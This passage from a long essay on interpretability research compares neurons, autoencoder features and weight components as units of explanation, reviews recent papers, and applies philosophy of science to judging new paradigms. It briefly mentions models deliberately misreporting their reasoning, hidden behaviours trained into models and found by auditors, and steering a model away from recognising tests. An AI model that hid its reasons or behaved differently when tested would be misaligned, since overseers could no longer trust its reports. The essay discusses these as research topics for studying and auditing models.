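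Cammarata answers that understanding a network compounds, as in a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each solved part limits what the neighbouring parts can be. thezvi quotes him as arguing that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pull one fuzzy concept such as deception out of it. If understanding does compound, circuits explained later should take less work than those explained earlier, and researchers could measure that. He labels as highly speculative the further idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

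MIT Technology Review published two other criticisms, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be true, because they measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron in a model responds to without knowing how the model writes a working program. Potts's description fitted the language-model results better in October than a month later, when Goodfire published the technical paper the essay had promised.

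### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 10 November, stud
 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results are not a direct check on the essay's figures for GPT-2 XL or Qwen3-32B. Its five authors, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire.

They began by listing ways they might be wrong. Single neurons might rarely have a recognisable role, so that only groups of neurons or directions could be interpreted. A neuron's strongest activations might occur on inputs that no short description covers. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires. They tested each possibility, which answers some of the complaints about loose definitions.

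Tigges and colleagues also changed the test for whether a neuron does one job. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped these connections into "modes". One neuron they describe is about Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". They report that most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of the effect, but concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

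Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers each time it processed text raised its loss by 2.9 per cent. One would expect a larger increase if networks stored most of their information in weak, overlapping patterns.

But a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in computing power lowers a model's loss by 10 per cent. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss would then make the model only as good as one trained with little more than half the computing power. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million could depend entirely on weak activations without noticeably affecting the average.

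The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description that said "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every mountain state. Comparing against passages about Utah would be a better test. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is harder to do with a wrong description, but it still tests only the strongest activations.

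The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, and measured how much of the added loss this removed. They scored the result as a share of the most that any replacement could remove, and reported 73 per cent. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement removed 8 of them, a description that removed 5.84 would get that score. This is much stronger evidence than a convincing label, because the predicted activations had to work in place of some of the neuron's own.

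All of these results concern only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range, and only the layers of neurons. In a transformer, these layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between words and have no neurons of this kind, so a complete explanation has to cover both.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, which makes results from other groups more valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

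On 23 November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is relevant to Sharkey's puzzle about features that span layers.

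One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John". It activates both for a question about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper, and for one about the author of a Gospel, who is John. The neuron looks polysemantic if it is judged only by its inputs. An existing automated description of it didn't mention the name.

Whether this neuron has a single function depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer can treat it as a "John" neuron when changing what the model writes, but can't rely on it to detect questions about hacking, because it would also activate during Bible study. Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent is a share of cases and Cammarata's 90 per cent is a share of poles, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of how clean neurons are.

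Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. Using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. These are respectable results for a unit that needs no training of its own, and they give researchers another easy baseline for testing new autoencoders.

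### Comparing the three units

Neurons and weights may be less opposed as units of explanation than they look. When Filan asked about the freedom to combine weights in any proportion, Sharkey said that networks seem to have some tendency to line up with their neurons. If so, he expected parameter decomposition to reveal this on its own. Repeatedly getting the weights of single neurons from a decomposition would support Cammarata, even though the evidence came from the rival method.

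The case for neurons conflicts more directly with the case for features, at least where features depend on superposition. Cammarata's essay and the three publications that followed it have weakened the claim that single neurons are hopeless as units of explanation. But they haven't shown that weak activations or combinations of neurons are unimportant for rare behaviours, which a safety auditor would most want to know about.

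| Criterion | Neurons | Features found by autoencoders | Components of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Fixed by the architecture, though "one job" is not | Unsettled | Fixed by three conditions, given a dataset and a measure of simplicity |
| Completeness | Leaves out attention, and evidence is best for strong activations | Reconstruction leaves an error | Adds up to all the weights, but may include a large part nobody understands |
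| Simplicity | No second model, but a neuron may have several modes | Few active latents, but splitting and absorption | Few active components of low rank |
| Stability | Everyone who studies a model has the same neurons | Two runs on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of latents | Depends on the data, so needs repeated runs |
| Usefulness | Steers about as well as trained methods; usually detects less well than trained classifiers | Good at revealing the unexpected; often loses to probes | Language-model evidence so far is mainly about preserving predictions |

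Completeness and usefulness favour different units here, so no unit is best on every criterion. The experiments below would distinguish between the units better than another round of labelled examples would.

| Experiment | Result that favours one unit | Result that favours the other |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off weak neuron activations and test rare behaviours | **Neurons:** the behaviours survive | **Features:** they fail, but return when researchers restore a feature's direction |
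| Train small and large versions of a model and have blind graders compare the neurons | **Neurons:** small versions have broader but related categories | **Features:** small versions mix unrelated things |
| Decompose the weights of a layer several times, without favouring neurons | **Neurons:** most components match single neurons | **Weights:** the same components return each time and cut across neurons |
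| Predict a model's output on new inputs after changing a latent or removing a component, with equal budgets | **Features:** predictions from latents are more accurate | **Weights:** predictions from components are more accurate |

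## Judging a new paradigm before hindsight is available

The experiments that would decide between neurons, features and weights could take years, but a funder has to choose what to support now. When Madsen and colleagues proposed three new paradigms in 2024, they wrote that we can truly know only in retrospect whether a paradigm brought meaningful progress.

A new paradigm is hard to judge partly because evidence is missing. Nobody knows yet whether a method that explains a small model will also explain a large one, though somebody will probably have tried within five years. The standards may also change before the evidence arrives. If a new paradigm wins, its supporters will write the textbooks and decide which results count, so later judgments of it will partly reflect their standards. Waiting for more evidence therefore gives the standards more time to shift. A funder can prepare for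 the new evidence and the changing standards by writing down now what she expects from a framework and how she intends to judge it.

### Problems that disappear after a revolution

When scientists change paradigms, they sometimes stop working on problems that the old tradition considered vital. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists who accepted Newton's theory came to regard the question of what makes bodies attract each other as illegitimate, and it returned only when general relativity offered an answer. In Kuhn's example from chemistry, the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other by supposing that they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry explained burning better but had no comparable account of the metals. A historian who counts only the problems that chemists still cared about after Lavoisier would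 miss this loss.

Interpretability could lose problems in the same way. A rejected job applicant wants to know which parts of her application counted against her. Researchers designed importance measures to answer that question, though the answers were often poor. A dictionary of latents or a list of weight components doesn't answer it without much more work. If textbooks in 2035 define the field's task as decomposing networks into parts, researchers may no longer be trying to answer her question, and nobody will record that as a failure.

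Writing history from the winner's side can also distort what earlier researchers meant. As a graduate student, Kuhn thought parts of Aristotle's physics were nonsense because he read "motion" in the modern sense of a change of place, while Aristotle's word also covered growth and other kinds of change. Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake when they read old papers on "features". They can also treat an old observation as early evidence for whatever theory is now popular, as happened with the cat-and-car neuron before Cammarata's rereading.

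When researchers claim success for a new framework, a reviewer can guard against both by scoring it on its own list of problems and on the list the field had before it arrived.

### What progress could mean

Even people who agree on the evidence may disagree about progress, because they mean different things by it. A result from OpenAI helps tell these meanings apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how a small language model closes lists in Python code. Python puts a list between square brackets, so a list inside another list can need two closing brackets in a row. The researchers concluded that one attention head tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and that a later head checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets.

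The numbers below are invented, with 0.3 as the level above which the model writes two brackets.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | One bracket, correctly |
| Nested list | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | Two brackets, correctly |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, wrongly |
| Flat list after a stray open bracket | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | Two brackets, wrongly |

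After studying the circuit, Gao and colleagues expected the model to make two kinds of error. They then fooled it by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list, and by making nested lists very long. The long nested lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability.

Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, have described scientific progress as getting closer to the truth. On this view, the result is progress if the model really averages its brackets, even if nobody has good evidence that it does. Alexander Bird objected in "What Is Scientific Progress?" (2007) that a lucky guess can be true without advancing science. He thinks progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which requires justification. By his standard, the circuit diagram would be much less of an advance without the two successful predictions.

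Finnur Dellsén argued in 2016 that progress consists of increasing understanding, which he ties to being able to explain and predict more. The bracket result does well by this standard because a programmer who knows about the averaging can foresee failures on lists she has never tried. Kuhn and the philosopher Larry Laudan instead measured progress by the problems that scientists solve. The result solves one small problem by explaining why models get long lists wrong, but someone who wants to know how a frontier model might plan a deception could fairly say that it doesn't solve her problem.

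Kuhn also compared science to evolution, which has no fixed goal. He thought scientists move away from the anomalies of their current theory rather than towards a final truth. If he was right, nobody can measure how far interpretability is from a final truth, but a reviewer can check which anomalies a new framework has resolved.

The same result often counts as progress under one of these accounts but not under another. Anthropic's researchers solved a practical problem when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, although they understood little of what happened inside the model. Researchers who claim progress should therefore state which kind they mean, so that a later reviewer can't substitute another kind unnoticed.

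### Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a line of research while it is still under way. His 1970 essay on the methodology of scientific research programmes describes a programme as a series of theories with a shared "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up. When something goes wrong, they instead adjust a "protective belt" of assumptions around the core. For sparse autoencoders, the core might be the idea that networks represent features as directions, and the belt might include the form of the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size.

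Supporters of every programme make such adjustments, so Lakatos looked at what the adjustments achieve. He called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate facts already known. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. The comet's return was a success for Newton's programme because nobody had adjusted the theory to fit it.

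An episode described by Barez and colleagues shows the difference in interpretability. In 2022, researchers tried a function called SoLU, which makes strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. More neurons then represented one recognisable thing. But the network also packed many features into the suppressed neurons, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify them again. A defender of SoLU could have replied that only the clean neurons matter, but that would have explained away the failure without predicting anything. It was better to suspect that constraining one part of a network moves superposition to another, and so to constrain the whole network. OpenAI's researchers did this by forcing most of the weights to zero. This change was progressive by Lakatos's standard because the resulting circuits led them to the errors on long lists.

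Paul Feyerabend pointed out that Lakatos's standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, and if it is reasonable to wait one year, it is hard to say why it would be unreasonable to wait two. Lakatos's own example of William Prout makes the objection hard to dismiss. In 1815 Prout proposed that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5, and many gave up on the idea. In the twentieth century, researchers found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37. A funder who had stopped supporting Prout's followers in 1860 would have judged their record correctly but abandoned an important idea.

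Lakatos replied that a scientist may stick with a degenerating programme as long as he admits how badly it is doing. He added that journals could reject its papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. This doesn't answer Feyerabend, since refusing a grant also relies on a guess about whether the programme will recover.

Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) is more helpful to a funder because it separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, after allowing for its anomalies, but they may reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster. Suppose one interpretability framework has solved 20 problems, up from 19 last year, and another has solved 5, up from 1. An engineer who must choose a safety monitor today should rely on the first, but a funder can support the second without believing that it is true.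 The time limit can then apply to the grant, so the funder can stop paying after two years without having to decide whether the framework has failed.

Counting problems is less objective than the example suggests, because researchers can divide one problem into ten. That is another reason to settle the list of problems before the work starts.

### A record that can begin today

A reviewer can turn these ideas into a file with three kinds of entry:

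1. **Predictions made in advance.** Write down the date, the prediction and the result that would count as a failure. Gao and colleagues reported their prediction and its test in the same paper, so readers have to trust them about the order. A dated public note would remove the doubt. The file should include the predictions that failed, because two successes out of two tests mean much more than two out of forty.
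2. **Repairs made after a failure.** Note what failed, what the researchers changed and what the changed framework predicts that the old one didn't. If the last of these is blank, the repair may still be worth having, but it is no evidence for the framework.
3. **Problems the framework was not built for.** Success on these is hard to arrange beforehand. OpenAI's researchers made most weights zero in order to find small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) then used such models to ask whether a single weight can have a meaning of its own, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary models.

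The three paradigms that Madsen and colleagues proposed in 2024 are a good first case for such a file, because each came with written beliefs that later results can support or contradict. All three start with a general-purpose network and train it with explanation in mind, without building explanation into the architecture. Madsen and colleagues offered them mainly to show that new paradigms are possible, and said that a fourth, unknown idea might turn out to be the important one.

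### Learning to explain faithfully

In the learn-to-faithfully-explain paradigm, developers choose an explanation method and train the model so that the method's explanations of it become faithful. Supporters of this paradigm have to believe that a measure of faithfulness simple enough to train on is good enough despite being approximate, and that training on it won't reduce the model's performance on its main task.

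Early versions trained an explainer and a predictor together. Suppose the explainer picks three words from each job application and passes only those to the predictor, which decides whether to hire the applicant. Both are rewarded when the decision is right. The explainer could learn to send "the", "of" and "and" whenever the applicant should be rejected, and "a", "in" and "to" whenever she should be accepted. The predictor would learn this code and make accurate decisions, but the three words wouldn't explain those decisions, because the explainer had already made them. Madsen and colleagues report that Jethani and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2021.

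Researchers responded by training the two models separately, so that the predictor can't learn a code, or by replacing the explainer with an algorithm that removes unnecessary parts of the input. These repairs address the known failure, but in 2024 it was still uncertain whether the explanations would stay faithful on inputs unlike the training data, and this is the prediction to look for in later work. The broader idea of training for explanation and prediction at the same time has since been applied to large language models. However, the main example, Steerling-8B, also has an architectural constraint, so we can't tell from its results whether training alone would have been enough.

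### Models whose faithfulness can be measured

The faithfulness measurable model paradigm has a more modest aim. Developers train the model so that somebody can check how faithful a given explanation is, but they don't try to make any explanation faithful.

The check hides a word that an explanation ranks as important, which should change the prediction if the ranking is right. Suppose the hiring model recommends an applicant with a probability of 0.90. One explanation ranks "engineer" first, and hiding that word lowers the probability to 0.85. Another ranks "men's" first, and hiding that word lowers the probability to 0.30, so the second explanation does better.

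This works only if the model can handle text with gaps. An ordinary model may react to the gap itself. Masked language models learn to fill in hidden words, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that their training usually hides only 12 or 15 per cent of them, while the check may hide anything from none to all. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model on texts with gaps across this whole range, then using a statistical test to check that incomplete texts are no longer unusual inputs for the model. This requires no separate stand-in model, so the measurement applies to the model that people will actually use.

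Once faithfulness is easy to measure, a computer can in principle search for the explanation that scores highest. The search quickly gets harder as texts get longer, because a 20-word text has about a million possible subsets of words and a 100-word text has more than 10³⁰. Madsen and colleagues listed efficient search as an open challenge in 2024, so the belief that the search is feasible still needs evidence on long texts.

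Madsen now works at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe extending the training method from fine-tuning to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by reconstructing texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is hidden. Other researchers developed this kind of training to generate text, but it also gives the model the practice with missing tokens that the faithfulness check requires.

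An investigator who can read gaps can still reach the wrong conclusion. Steerling-8B's developers measure a token's importance by hiding that token and recording how the score of the output changes. An application might contain both "men's chess club" and "he". If either is enough to reveal the applicant's gender, hiding one at a time changes nothing, and both get an importance of zero. Hiding them together might reverse the recommendation. To rule this out, the investigator has to try combinations, which brings back the search problem.

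### Models that explain themselves

In the self-explaining paradigm, the same model produces both an answer and an explanation of it. Madsen and colleagues considered this quite dangerous because developers were training chatbots on explanations that people liked. People don't know how a chatbot works, so the training rewarded explanations for being convincing. In 2024 they knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

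The following year, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) offered a partial solution in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They replaced human opinion with the results of interpretability methods, fine-tuning models to describe what their features encode, how their internal activations affect each other, and which input tokens influence an output. For the hiring model, a training example might record that removing "men's" changes the recommendation, and the model would learn to report this when asked.

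After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds to a nontrivial degree. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that a model can make some use of its access to its own internals. But a model trained this way can also learn the mistakes of the methods that supplied the answers, such as a wrong label for an autoencoder's latent.

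Most self-explanations that people see have no such training behind them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Barez and colleagues review the evidence and describe several ways the text can mislead. A model may have memorised an answer and then write a plausible derivation. It may give contradictory explanations when somebody rephrases the question, or express high confidence in a wrong explanation. It might also misreport its reasons deliberately.

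Stated reasoning may be more faithful, however, when a model needs it to solve the task. A model that can multiply two large numbers only by writing out the steps has to use those steps, but one that has memorized the capital of France can answer correctly whatever reasoning it writes. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. Belinda Li, who co-wrote the survey, led the 2025 work on self-explanation and so has some stake in how the subject is seen, though the survey still calls self-reports relatively weak evidence.

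People can test a model's self-explanation like any other explanation. If the hiring model's explanation is that it relied on five years of engineering experience, they can change the five to one and see whether the recommendation changes. They can also ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers with the results of a probe or circuit analysis. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone can't establish that something is absent, so no number of consistent answers will show that the model doesn't use gender.

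### Weight-sparse transformers

The intrinsic paradigm, in which the explanation is part of the model's design, looked weak in 2024 because its networks were often only partly interpretable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers address this by constraining nearly every part of the network. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

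They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything outside it frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another records which type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Deleting a circuit's few parts from the otherwise intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

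A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the ordinary model cost a million dollars to train, the sparse one would cost between 100 million and a billion. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In a forum comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the need to train a new model a downside, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

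They would rather use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. If bridges work for harder behaviours, the intrinsic paradigm would become a tool for the post-hoc one.

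Other researchers soon checked the central claim. The 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. This can happen because the search selects for any small circuit that performs the task, even if the full model performs it differently. Gao and colleagues had written that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their bracket prediction is harder to dismiss, since the full model made the expected mistakes, but a reviewer shouldn't treat it as evidence for the circuits from the other 19 tasks.

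The paper calls its approach "a new paradigm", but other groups' use of the approach is better evidence of that than the label. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), for example, trains models of about 416 million parameters at several levels of sparsity, with up to 90 per cent of weights set to zero, to study how much claims about circuits depend on the method. In Laudan's terms, these researchers are pursuing weight sparsity, which they can do without accepting that its circuits are faithful.

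### A language model with built-in concepts

Steerling-8B comes much closer to ordinary language models in size and ability. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Its developers made a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the model chooses a token, it has to express its internal state in terms of concepts, and the score of each possible token is a sum:

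score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

Suppose the score for "accept" is 2.0, of which 1.2 comes from "engineering", 0.5 from "sports" and 0.3 from the remainder. Removing "engineering" at this point must lower the score to 0.8. This follows from the design, so nobody has to run an experiment.

The labels are less certain than the arithmetic. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs warn of concept leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The 0.5 would still be correct, but an auditor who relied on the label would miss the discrimination. The sum also starts after the main body of the network has run, so it doesn't explain why the model found "sports" in the application. This is a milder form of the weakness that discredited attention scores. The developers acknowledge it and say that their guarantee covers specified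 questions and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average score of open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), had compared it with models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models also had more training. In a more informative experiment, Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. The company found that the module reduced performance only slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow with scale. Guide Labs' measures of interpretability improved as the models got larger.

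The team also used small models to predict how the large one would turn out, and a reviewer's file needs predictions of this kind. The predicted loss was off by at most 0.11 nats, so the typical probability the large model gave to the right token was within about 12 per cent of the forecast. Three of the four interpretability measures were also close to their predicted values. These figures all come from the company that made the model, so an independent group should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on them.

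### The expectations of 2024

| What people expected | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training on an approximate measure of faithfulness is enough | Explainers could cheat, and the repairs need testing on unusual inputs | Cannot yet be judged |
| Developers can make faithfulness measurable without hurting performance | Training with gaps works in a model with 8 billion parameters, but its separate cost is unclear | First half held; second half cannot yet be judged |
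| Computers can find the most faithful explanation | The number of combinations explodes on long texts | Cannot yet be judged |
| Models can learn to describe their own reasoning accurately | Training helps on specific questions with checkable answers; general accounts are often unfaithful | Held in narrow cases |
| Learning to explain itself doesn't make a model worse at other tasks | Barez and colleagues report that general ability can decline | Failed as a general rule |
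| Intrinsic models can match black boxes | Weight-sparse models cost 100 to 1,000 times more; Steerling-8B comes much closer | Failed so far for weight sparsity; open for built-in concepts |
| New paradigms won't completely replace the old ones | Researchers still work in both the intrinsic and the post-hoc paradigm | Held so far |

The boundaries between the paradigms have held up less well than some of the beliefs. Madsen and colleagues presented measurable faithfulness as an alternative to architectural constraints, but two years later Steerling-8B combined the two. A funder who backed only proposals that fitted a single paradigm might have turned this model down.

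A well-designed experiment would be enough to settle some of the open verdicts. To measure how much training with gaps hurts performance, researchers could use the same amount of compute to train two models that differ only in whether they have gaps. To test built-in concepts, an outside team could secretly train a bias into a copy of Steerling-8B and see whether auditors who read its concept contributions find the bias more often than auditors who see only its answers. Before they start, the teams should publish the margin that would count as a failure.

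## Deciding whether to replace, combine or keep several frameworks

After judging two frameworks, a reviewer or funder still has to decide whether the new one should replace the old one, researchers should combine the two, or both should continue.

| Outcome | Evidence that justifies it | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | The frameworks disagree about an intervention, the old one's prediction fails, and the new one also solves the problems that the old one solved | Researchers dropped some of the old problems without solving them |
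| Combine | Each explains something the other can't, and together they predict a result that neither predicted alone | The combination predicts nothing new |
| Keep both permanently | They answer different questions, or agree about every intervention that both cover | Somebody finds an intervention on which they disagree |
| Keep both for now | They conflict, but no available test can decide between them | Nobody is working on such a test |

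Two frameworks can be kept indefinitely if they answer different questions. An importance measure and a circuit can coexist, for example, because a rejected job applicant and an engineer want to know different things. If two frameworks make conflicting claims, both should be kept only until the evidence arrives. For example, some researchers think weak neuron activations carry essential information, while others think they mostly don't, and an experiment could prove one group wrong. Keeping both frameworks temporarily may lead to the same grants this year as keeping both permanently.

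Researchers can also replace a framework for only one purpose. An engineer might use probes instead of autoencoders to detect gender in the hiring model, but keep using autoencoders to find biases that nobody has thought of.

### Waves and particles

Madsen and colleagues expect the old interpretability paradigms to survive alongside new ones, and compare this with the history of light. In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton insisted that light consists of particles, against Christiaan Huygens's view that it is a wave. Physicists now describe it as both and still teach both descriptions.

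Physicists kept neither Newton's particle theory of light nor the original wave theory. Newton's theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted the opposite, which Léon Foucault confirmed in 1850. Physicists later gave up the idea that light waves need a material to travel through, and they found that light knocks electrons out of metal as if it arrived in packets. Quantum mechanics replaced both theories and explained why both descriptions had seemed right. When very faint light passes through two narrow slits, it lands on a screen one spot at a time, as particles would, but thousands of spots form the stripes that waves would produce. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate the probability of a spot at each point.

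The analogy therefore supports keeping two descriptions when a better theory explains where each one works. Interpretability has no such theory. Nobody can calculate in advance whether an explanation from the intrinsic or the post-hoc paradigm will be faithful, so the history of light gives no reason to assume that both paradigms are partly right. Madsen and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which both sides were wrong. Some mathematicians dismissed Georg Cantor's infinities as nonsense, while others hoped to prove all of mathematics from his set theory. The infinities turned out to be important, but Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements can't be proved.

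The two interpretability paradigms also differ from theories of light because they are partly about what people should build. Newton and Huygens had to explain the same light, but one bank can build a readable model while another explains a black box.

Madsen and colleagues have more practical reasons to expect the two paradigms to coexist. Linear regression is an intrinsic method in their sense, and people will keep using it. Madsen and colleagues would also praise a company that chose a model because people can read it, if the company measured how faithful the explanations were. These reasons support keeping both paradigms for different jobs, even if the analogy with light fails.

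Explanations can also complement fairness metrics, which measure how a model treats groups that somebody has already named. In one investigation of automated hiring, a hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs typing patient data into a computer. In another case, applicants for a clerk's job were rejected unless they mentioned floor-buffing. Nobody would have put floor-buffing in a fairness metric, but an explanation might reveal the rule, and a metric could then measure how many people it affected.

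### Why scientists might want rivals

Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists need incompatible theories even when one theory seems to be doing well, because some failures of an accepted theory become visible only in comparison with a rival (summarised in Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026, *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*).

Feyerabend's best-known example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of small particles in water. Botanists and physicists had known about it since the 1820s, but few thought it conflicted with the laws of thermodynamics. In 1905, Albert Einstein used the rival view that heat is the motion of molecules to calculate how far the particles should drift. His calculation helped physicists recognise the jiggling as an exception to the strict form of the second law.

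Interpretability has a similar case. InceptionV1 seemed to store its car feature in a combination of neurons. While arguing for neurons as the unit of explanation, Cammarata asked whether any later neuron reads that combination, a question that someone who accepts superposition has little reason to ask.

Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012) distinguishes the benefits of tolerating several scientific systems from those of letting them interact. Tolerance gives scientists a fallback if the favoured system fails and lets different systems serve different purposes. Interaction lets scientists compete, borrow results from other systems, and combine systems for a particular job. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on quantum physics for its atomic clocks and on relativity to correct them. If autoencoder researchers and parameter decomposition researchers never test each other's predictions,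 the field gets only the benefits of tolerance.

Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, puts more emphasis on integration. Biologists have explained the division of labour in insect colonies through genetic differences, learning and simple interactions between workers. Each model isolates one cause, so the models don't necessarily conflict. But to explain a particular colony, a biologist has to work out how the causes combine. Likewise, an account of neurons may explain how the hiring model recognises a chess club, and an account of attention may explain how that information reaches the recommendation. Neither explains the whole decision, so someone still has to combine them.

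### Why scientists might want one framework

Kuhn thought that scientists make detailed progress because they don't have to defend their foundations in every paper, and that a shared paradigm helps them find anomalies because it gives them precise expectations. Feyerabend disagreed with him about anomalies, and both have good examples. In support of Kuhn, astronomers found the discrepancy in Mercury's motion by applying Newton's theory carefully, decades before anyone had general relativity to compare it with. Researchers also found polysemantic neurons while trying to explain networks neuron by neuron.

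A shared framework makes results easier to combine. If ten groups train autoencoders on the same layer and report the same measures, an eleventh group can start from the best design. The eleventh group will spend much of its time translating between results if each group uses its own unit of explanation.

Some of these benefits require only shared tests. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of deep learning's rapid progress over the past decade to work organised around agreed benchmarks. Groups can build very different models and still compare them on the same images. Interpretability researchers could similarly disagree about features and weights but agree to predict the effects of the same interventions.

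Keeping rival frameworks also delays agreement. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) accept that diverse research is crucial but warn that the mechanisms that produce it can do harm when scientists are slow to agree on a successful theory. In interpretability, such a delay might mean another year of building safety monitors on the worse method.

### A simulation of pluralists and monists

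Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin simulated a simplified version of the chemical revolution, since historians can't rerun the real one with a different mixture of opinions. Their agents measure how much of a substance burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. The mass should fall under the phlogiston theory and rise under the oxygen theory.

A pluralist agent keeps estimates of these quantities under each theory and a probability for each theory. It can tell other agents what it expects under a theory, how strongly it supports that theory, or both. A monist agent has one set of estimates and no probabilities for rival theories. After an observation, a pluralist checks how well each theory predicted it before revising the estimates, so a theory loses support for a bad prediction even if the agent can adjust its estimates afterwards.

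In one experiment, 16 pluralists saw burning substances lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. They came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain after the change, and then switched to oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues compare that period of uncertainty to a scientific crisis.

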